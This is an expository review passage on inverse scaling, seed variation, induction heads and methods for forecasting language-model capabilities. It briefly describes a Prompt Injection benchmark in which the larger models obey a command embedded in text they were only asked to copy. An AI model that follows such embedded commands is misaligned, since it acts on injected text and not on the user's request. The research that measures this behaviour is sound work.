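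Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier distractor task, though they call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly. A NeQA question, for example, asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. In their explanation, small models can't handle the question and guess. Medium-sized models connect "beagle" with "dog" but miss the "not", so they do worse than guessing. Large enough models also take the "not" into account. Smaller models also seemed to ignore a negation in the question about heat flow that Wu and Lo found in MMLU.

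The largest model can still do poorly on a task when the curve rises at the end. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Because there are only four sizes of PaLM, the upward turn can also depend on a single model's score.

The prompt also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the four remaining cases of inverse scaling became flat or U-shaped. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, scores on four tasks rose steadily with size, and scores on Modus Tollens were almost perfect at every size. The rise on Redefine, one of the four, was partly because the smaller models had got worse.

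Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then declined. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't copy the sentence, while the largest followed instructions well enough to obey the command.

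Similar reversals can happen within a single training run. McKenzie and colleagues found that scores on some tasks fell as training went on, especially in larger models. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that a model may therefore unexpectedly get worse later in training at a task it once did well.

These reversals are a more serious problem for forecasters than noise is. A forecaster who extrapolated from the contest's original models would have predicted the wrong direction of change for most of the tasks on PaLM. Testing more small models would have made the estimate of the decline more precise, but would not have revealed the reversal.

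### Reversals in newer models

Newer models do well on many of the contest's tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can write out long reasoning before answering. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect. The results show that the failures of 2022 were not permanent limits, but they don't show where each trend turned, because these models are not different sizes of one design.

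But Gema and colleagues also found new tasks on which more reasoning made answers worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. Without a set reasoning budget, and with five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The R1 result may overstate the effect of length, because a confused model may write more. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

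Inverse scaling with model size also persists on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. On these problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. The problems were selected because small models did better on them, so their share of the total (7.7%) is more informative than the size of the gap.

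In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on eight standard benchmarks. The models came from four families, and they compared each pair within a family on each category of question. The smaller model won by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), and the larger model was ahead in 74.8%.

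Among the families and categories with at least one such reversal, 87% of the accuracy curves went both up and down. On questions about the mechanics of materials, for example, the eight InternVL models scored, from smallest to largest, 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 29 questions, where each is worth 3.4 points, so the smaller ups and downs could easily be chance.

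Chance probably explains some of the 375 reversals too. Only 133 were statistically significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Better evidence that some reversals are real is that 13 categories showed them in at least three of the four model families. The strongest cases involved comparing several images. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion by 22 percentage points.

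Saxena and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the reversals to size alone, because models in a family can also differ in training data and image processing. In 326 of the 375 cases, the larger model had at least twice as many parameters as the smaller one. But when they compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one won by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons. The larger model was therefore rarely clearly worse at a category of question when the size gap was very large, but it was clearly worse more often when the gap was more modest.

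## Training experiments that repeat runs and look inside the model

Nearly all the comparisons so far use one training run for each model size. But two runs with the same model size, text and settings produce different models, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the text in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If a small model fails a task and a larger one succeeds, the extra parameters may be the reason, or the larger model may have had a lucky seed. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, because it only measures the same two models more precisely.

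To separate the effect of scale from chance, researchers have to train many models at each size. Using the same seed number at every size isn't enough, since it gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Training many models is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small ones.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on addition and counting in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised in February 2026), using 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. They tested the models on longer problems than any in training. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models had to write out every number between two given numbers, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

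At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that failed and one of runs that largely succeeded, so the shape of the scaling curve depended on the seed. On the counting task, accuracy rose suddenly with size for seed 93 and steadily for seed 205. These were the most extreme of the 250 seeds, but a researcher who had trained only one of these series would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the task.

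A made-up example shows how a gradual change in the chance of success can produce a jump. Suppose that a run which learns a task scores 90%, a run which doesn't scores 0%, and the chance of learning it rises evenly over four model sizes:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run learns the task | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score over many runs | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
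| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, at any of the three steps. There is a 39% chance that the score falls at one or more steps, and an 8% chance that it doesn't change at all. The researcher would need repeated runs to see the steady rise in the first two rows.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on addition. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. But highly successful runs first appeared at a threshold of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and immediately formed a separate cluster. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. A graph with one run per size can therefore overstate how large a model has to be to learn a skill, because a single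 run will usually fail at sizes where success is possible but unlikely.

Chance can also produce inverse scaling. When the researchers made the counting models wider, average accuracy fell and then rose. But among runs that scored at least 50%, average accuracy rose steadily with width, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. The U-shaped curves for PaLM might have a similar cause, but one run per size isn't enough to check.

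In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, either moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per configuration, each with a different random seed, and tested them on such sentences. In one configuration, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The larger models were more systematic but varied more from seed to seed.

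Both rules give almost perfect answers on sentences like those in training. A developer who tested only such sentences could hardly have told which rule a model had learned until someone gave it a different kind of sentence.

### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this with 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

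When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level at 10%.

The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. If there were only one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. By contrast, the average training loss of the 80 models varied little between runs and had one smooth peak.

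This is some of the most direct evidence for the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities, but the capability is modest. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, so a model near 0% isn't producing valid answers. The models split mainly into those that had relearned the multiple-choice format and those that hadn't, and many in the upper cluster may have known little more than the format. The original Qwen model could already do the task, so randomising its last layers and retraining it may not produce the same kind of variation as pretraining from scratch.

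### Seed variation on ordinary benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, the differences between seeds are usually smaller. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Including the originals, this gave ten runs per size. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers by the paper's criterion, and both had spikes in training loss.

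The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where each model uses every option equally often, two models with that κ choose the same option on about 62% of questions, so they could have nearly identical scores and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

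Benchmark scores still vary between runs in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when every run used the same data in the same order. Scores on HellaSwag and on a measure of Wikipedia prediction were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports downstream task averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters, but scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. The estimated effect of first training the model on an artificial language ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on BLiMP, so one run could not have shown whether that training helped or hurt.

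### Attention patterns and sudden improvement

The repeated Pythia runs also let researchers study when each model acquires a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all ten seeds at each of the five sizes on four tasks: copying a string, completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. For each task, they used one question and looked for each model's first checkpoint, or saved copy, that gave the correct token the highest probability.

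Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to copy strings by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. The successful runs learned at quite different times, though larger models learned earlier on average. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, so a change that took several hundred steps would still look instantaneous.

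To find out what had changed, they examined the models' attention heads. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and passes on information mainly from those with high weights. These weights are its attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new patterns could account for the new skill in three steps:

1. They recorded every head's pattern on the question in the first checkpoint that got it right.
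2. They gave the same question to the checkpoint just before it, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
3. They chose the heads with the largest effect, up to 16 of them, and replaced their patterns together.

The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance, with none of its parameters changed. Evidently it could already do the rest of the task and lacked only a way to draw information from the right tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the patterns themselves and performance improved. But the method needs patterns from a model that has already learned the skill, so nobody can use it to predict when a skill will appear.

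The experiment also suggests that models may not acquire a skill such as copying all at once, because the same model learned to copy different strings at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads important for copying different strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that models learn how to copy separately from when to copy.

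The researchers used artificial tasks to study why the right patterns are hard to find. In one, a small network had to calculate each output bit from three of 16 input bits. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly when attention heads found the relevant bits. When they pushed the attention weights towards those bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In another, the relevant tokens were always close together, but models given a long enough context made no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately, so more heads are more likely to find the pattern. This might also explain why larger Pythia models learn skills earlier and more reliably, but the artificial tasks can't establish that.

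As in the quantization model, skills arrived abruptly in these experiments. The results add an element of chance, since models trained on the same corpus acquired the same skill at different times, and some never acquired it. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to more sophisticated skills or to models with more than a billion parameters.

### Induction heads

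The best-known case of a circuit forming abruptly is older. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared again. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers:

- A previous-token head adds information to each token about the token before it, so the earlier "ley" now carries a record that it followed "Durs".
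- An induction head in a later layer uses that record to find the earlier "ley", and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so it is a general procedure rather than a list of memorised phrases.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period, typically between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models also became much better at using context during this period. Before it, their loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes.

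This change was visible as a bump in the training loss, unlike an improvement in arithmetic, because repeated sequences occur throughout ordinary text. During the bump, models got better at predicting some words and worse at predicting others. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models got worse at predicting "Potter" because they now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

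For small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. In small models without the usual layers between attention steps, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the ability to learn from context. One-layer models, which normally can't form the circuit, gained this ability when the researchers changed the architecture so that the circuit could form. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, in some cases with only about 15 checkpoints to compare. Olsson and colleagues called their overall case indirect.

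Although induction heads form abruptly, researchers can estimate when they will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which they begin to appear:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here N is that number of tokens, B is the number of sequences per training step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and repeated runs with three seeds gave similar times. Doubling the number of sequences per step makes the heads appear after about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer steps.

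A high correlation over such a wide range still allows sizeable errors in individual cases. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts that induction heads form at about 0.8 billion tokens. A later study of Pythia, described below, found almost no sign of them at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at about 2.1 billion. The two studies define formation differently, which may account for part of the gap. The formula still shows that the timing of an abrupt change inside a model can be roughly predictable.

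### Looking for an advance warning

The formula gives the same date for every seed with the same training settings. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when the induction head will form in an individual run by watching for the previous-token head, which it depends on and which forms earlier. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with the same settings but different seeds.

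In the 30 runs, the models learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs reached this threshold almost matched the order in which they learned the skill (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but even with the best possible threshold it came only 50 steps before the skill, when the loss was already falling because the models were learning it.

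Howe used 15 seeds to set the margin of error, then forecast the times for the other 15 as ranges about 300 steps wide. All 15 ranges were correct. The times did not vary much, since a guess of 6,525 steps for every run would have been off by at most 875, but the forecasts were clearly more precise than that single guess. A rule fixed in advance then gave correct ranges for all 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different language.

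To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn to continue repetitions, either because their text contained none or because they had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm never went off in these runs. In a second test language, where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, it went off in all ten because the previous-token head formed even though the models never learned the skill. Requiring an early improvement in the models' output as well removed these false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn.

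Halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the skill, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which the skill appears at about 1.19 times the step count of the alarm. This rule gave correct ranges for all five runs at a new learning rate.

Howe took unusual care to avoid false alarms, but the experiments concern one simple skill in very small models. Howe recorded the predictions in advance in a public code repository, but not with an outside registry. In checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open language models, the previous-token head also formed before the skill. Howe couldn't use these checkpoints to test forecasts for individual seeds, because each set of models had only one run per configuration.

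The method also depends on knowing which circuit to watch. In separate experiments on small networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after fitting their training data, Howe tried a signal that needed no labelled examples. The signal first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test. It raised false alarms and had largely been detecting changes the experimenter made to training. For most capabilities people worry about, no one has identified an early part of the circuit that could serve as an alarm. A company training its largest model also has only one run, and no blocked versions for measuring how often an alarm would be wrong.

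## Attempts to forecast capabilities before training

When forecasters don't know of a circuit to watch, they usually extrapolate test results. For example, a developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run might want to know how many science questions the finished model will get right. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ in what they extrapolate, how far ahead they predict, and whether they can be used before training begins.

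### From compute to task loss, then to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to extrapolate from small models because many of them score no better than chance. The two-step method therefore starts with task loss, the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which often begins to fall before accuracy begins to rise. Forecasters extrapolate task loss from small models to the large one, then convert the predicted loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to models for which they have measured both.

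Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a straight-line fit between training compute and task loss, followed by an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy. To fit the curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models trained for the forecast. But Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on a different mix of data with a different tokenizer, so it had to assume that a given task loss meant the same accuracy for both generations of models. The largest Llama 3 model also used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. Meta described the method as accurate and showed its results on ARC Challenge.

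Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of small models and used it to forecast the scores of two larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the larger models. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of both models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but had larger errors on four others.

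A made-up example shows where such errors can come from. Suppose a developer trains three small models and tests them on a benchmark with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%:

| Training compute (operations) | Task loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 25.2% |
| 10²¹ | 1.25 | 25.8% |
| 10²² | 1.10 | 28.6% |

Task loss falls by 0.15 nats with each tenfold increase in compute, so the developer forecasts 0.80 nats at 10²⁴ operations. The curve for the second step is

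accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between 25% and 100%, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 10 and L₀ is 0.80, the forecast is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

If the loss falls by only 0.125 nats per tenfold increase beyond 10²² operations, the large model ends up at 0.85 nats. The loss forecast is then wrong by about 6%, but accuracy is 53.3%, over 9 points lower than predicted. An error in the loss forecast affects the accuracy forecast most where the model is just acquiring the ability. The same error of 0.05 nats would change accuracy by less than 1 point if the loss were around 1.2 or 0.4, where the curve is nearly flat.

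The second step can add an error of its own. All three small models score close to chance, so they say very little about the shape of the curve. If k is 8 and L₀ is 0.725, the curve fits their accuracies to within 0.3 points, a difference far too small to detect with a thousand questions. But the two curves give quite different forecasts for the large model:

| Task loss of the large model | k = 10, L₀ = 0.80 | k = 8, L₀ = 0.725 |
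|---|---|---|
| 0.80 nats, as forecast | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.85 nats | 53.3% | 45.2% |

If the developer is wrong in both steps, the forecast of 62.5% is 17 points too high. The two errors could also partly cancel, but the developer cannot tell whether they do. Adding models that already score well above chance would help determine the curve, but no such models exist for a completely new ability.

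### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple leave out the intermediate loss in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fit accuracy, Q, directly to compute, C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The equation resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores, but it applies to the average accuracy on a whole benchmark. It produces an S-shaped curve without any break in the underlying trend. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, for example, successive increases raise a score Q of 0.2% to 5%, 22%, 47%, 69% and then 83%.

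Krajewski and colleagues fitted the equation to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

They also tried the two-step method on their own models. Its average error was more than 6% of the score, compared with 2.0% for the direct equation, which they attribute to errors compounding, as in the example above. Elsewhere the paper gives the direct equation's average error as 4.7% without explaining the difference, so the size of its advantage is unclear. A direct equation that allowed the trend to bend fitted the smaller models more closely but predicted the larger ones slightly worse. A good fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that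 a forecast will be right.

The direct method can predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about sudden jumps. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They say that extrapolation becomes reliable only after a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained models on C4, which is mostly ordinary web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed around chance, so there was no trend to fit.

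### Detecting an ability before it shows in the score

Two other methods test for early signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues train small models further on examples of the task. Models trained this way rise above chance at a smaller scale, and the more examples they train on, the smaller that scale is. Snell and colleagues measure how the scale changes as the number of examples falls, then extrapolate to predict the scale at which a model will rise above chance given only a few examples in its prompt.

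In the best cases, this method predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This matters because the method can be fitted to models that don't yet have the ability without extra training. But a fourfold increase is small. In each of the five model families that Wei and colleagues plotted, the largest model used more than four times as much compute as the second largest.

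Repeated sampling is meant for models that succeed so rarely that they score zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024) proposes letting the model keep trying until it succeeds. A forecaster can then distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 and extrapolate the trend.

The method requires many attempts to measure low success rates. The relative error of an estimated success rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes about 100 successes, or about a million attempts. The method also needs an automatic way to check answers, such as running the code a model writes. It doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, where random guesses often succeed.

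On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a problem at least once as a function of both compute and the number of attempts. Their predictions for combinations outside the fitted range were off by 2.8 points on average.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used public models instead in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. A single combination, close to a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

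Within each family, this general score, S, rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. Increasing compute tenfold raised the general score by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Ruan and colleagues suggest that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few underlying capabilities. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from those capabilities.

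To test this, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff between the two groups because some of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The table shows the typical errors, in percentage points of the rescaled score, on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. These errors are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

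| Task | Predicted from other benchmarks | Predicted from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

Predictions from other benchmarks were clearly more accurate across model families than predictions from compute alone. Errors of 10 points are still large, but they are much smaller than the jump in scores on these tasks. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's score on AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take many steps. The typical error was only about 1.5 points, though the test covered just two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

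However, the forecaster has to know the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, which normally means somebody has already trained it. If the model belongs to an existing family, its developer could first extrapolate those scores from compute, but the forecast would then have two sources of error. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

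### Forecasts made partway through a run

A developer who has already started training can use the early part of the run to forecast the rest. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to do this, using 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters on 24 datasets. The network predicts the rest of a new run's accuracy curve from the accuracies in the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to individual tokens of validation text.

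On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the intended rate.

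Hu and colleagues also tried two simpler versions, one that received only average probabilities on the validation text and one that received no information about the text. The version with no information did better than the one with averages on eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately. Probabilities for individual tokens improved the forecasts on all ten. Averaging apparently loses much of the information useful for predicting capabilities, since two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different tokens.

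Some tasks remained hard to forecast. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose trend was hard to see in earlier experiments, the network's average error was 5.3 points. Always guessing the average BoolQ score from the training runs would have given an error of 7.0 points.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probabilities to the right steps when it reads them. The researchers combined ten measures, such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for 80 possible metrics.

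One study fitted curves based on its own metrics to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and tested them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The average error on ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on ordinary loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. But the study's metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA their error was 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so the result doesn't yet show that the metrics can predict a larger model's performance from smaller models.

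Predicting which of two options will turn out better may be easier than predicting a score. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to predict which of two sets of training text would give a model with 1 billion parameters a higher average score. Across 25 sets, their predictions were right more than 85% of the time, and the tiny models took about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. However, this result is for the best of their 80 metrics, so a developer who had to choose one metric beforehand might do worse.

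### Equal loss and equal capability

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same on a task once they reached the same loss. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models and found a relationship between perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and the models' average error across many tasks. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer.

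Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, and found that accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both on easy tasks that small models could partly do. This may not hold for all models, though. Patel and colleagues cite Hong Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that models with nearly identical loss could differ substantially on downstream tasks.

Loss is a poor guide to capabilities when models are trained on different data. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and by their scores on difficult reasoning tests. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36. The models also differed in post-training, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Ranking the models by how well they followed expert solutions raised the correlation with the test rankings to 0.81.

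Even where the rule holds, it can only be used to predict that two models with the same loss will have similar capabilities, not what those capabilities will be. Suppose ten models with different designs have trained on the same text and reached a loss of 2.3, and all of them score 25% on MMLU. These results support the rule, but nobody could infer from them that scores will start to rise at 2.2, as they did in Du and colleagues' experiments. A developer could therefore predict exactly when a new model will reach a loss of 2.1 and still not know what it will be able to do at that loss.

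The rule is still very useful for choosing between designs. If one architecture reaches every level of loss with less compute than another, and both train on the same text, it should also need less compute to reach every capability. Lourie and colleagues recommend loss for this purpose because the developer doesn't have to know what the capabilities are. They consider loss unsuitable for choosing between datasets, and there is no dependable substitute because task scaling laws are unreliable (only 39% of tasks in their earlier study improved predictably).

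### Averages over many tasks and trends over time

Average scores tend to be easier to forecast than individual ones because errors in different directions partly cancel out. If a forecaster is off by 10 points on each of 40 benchmarks and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be off by 1.6 points. The errors don't cancel if the forecaster is too pessimistic on every benchmark.

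The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Individual benchmarks have been harder for people to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

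A steady rise in the index is a trend over calendar time, not a scaling law. Each year, developers use more compute, but they also improve their data, architectures and post-training. The trend doesn't separate these causes, and the top score can come from a different company each time. It can therefore be used to estimate roughly how good the best model will be next year, but not how much one company would gain from ten times the compute. It also can't be used to predict which abilities will improve, because the same rise in the index could come from better mathematics or better programming.

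*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates compute from time more carefully. It collects results from thousands of post-trained models. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models fall below, as a guide to what a developer could achieve with good post-training. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

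They then checked whether a boundary estimated from one period still held for models released in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a wide margin, because only 2% of models should be above the boundary and the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Each period after the first lasted only three months, and the test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

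The mathematics boundary kept rising as later models scored higher for the same pretraining compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low. Zhang and colleagues say a new training method could raise the other boundaries in the same way.

### What makes a forecast a fair test

The results above are hard to compare because the researchers attempted different tasks. The table shows how far each forecast reached and whether a developer could have made it before training began.

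| Forecast | Extrapolated from | Reach | Error on unseen models or later checkpoints | Possible before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | Task loss and accuracy of small models | About 100 times the compute | Within 2 points on four tasks, larger on four others | Yes |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy of smaller models | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average | Yes |
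| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on other benchmarks | From weaker to stronger public models | 6 to 11 points on four emergent tasks | Not directly |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the run | Up to 5 times the training | 2.0 points on average | No |
| Patel and colleagues | First 6% of the run | 18 times the training | 2.4 points on average | No |

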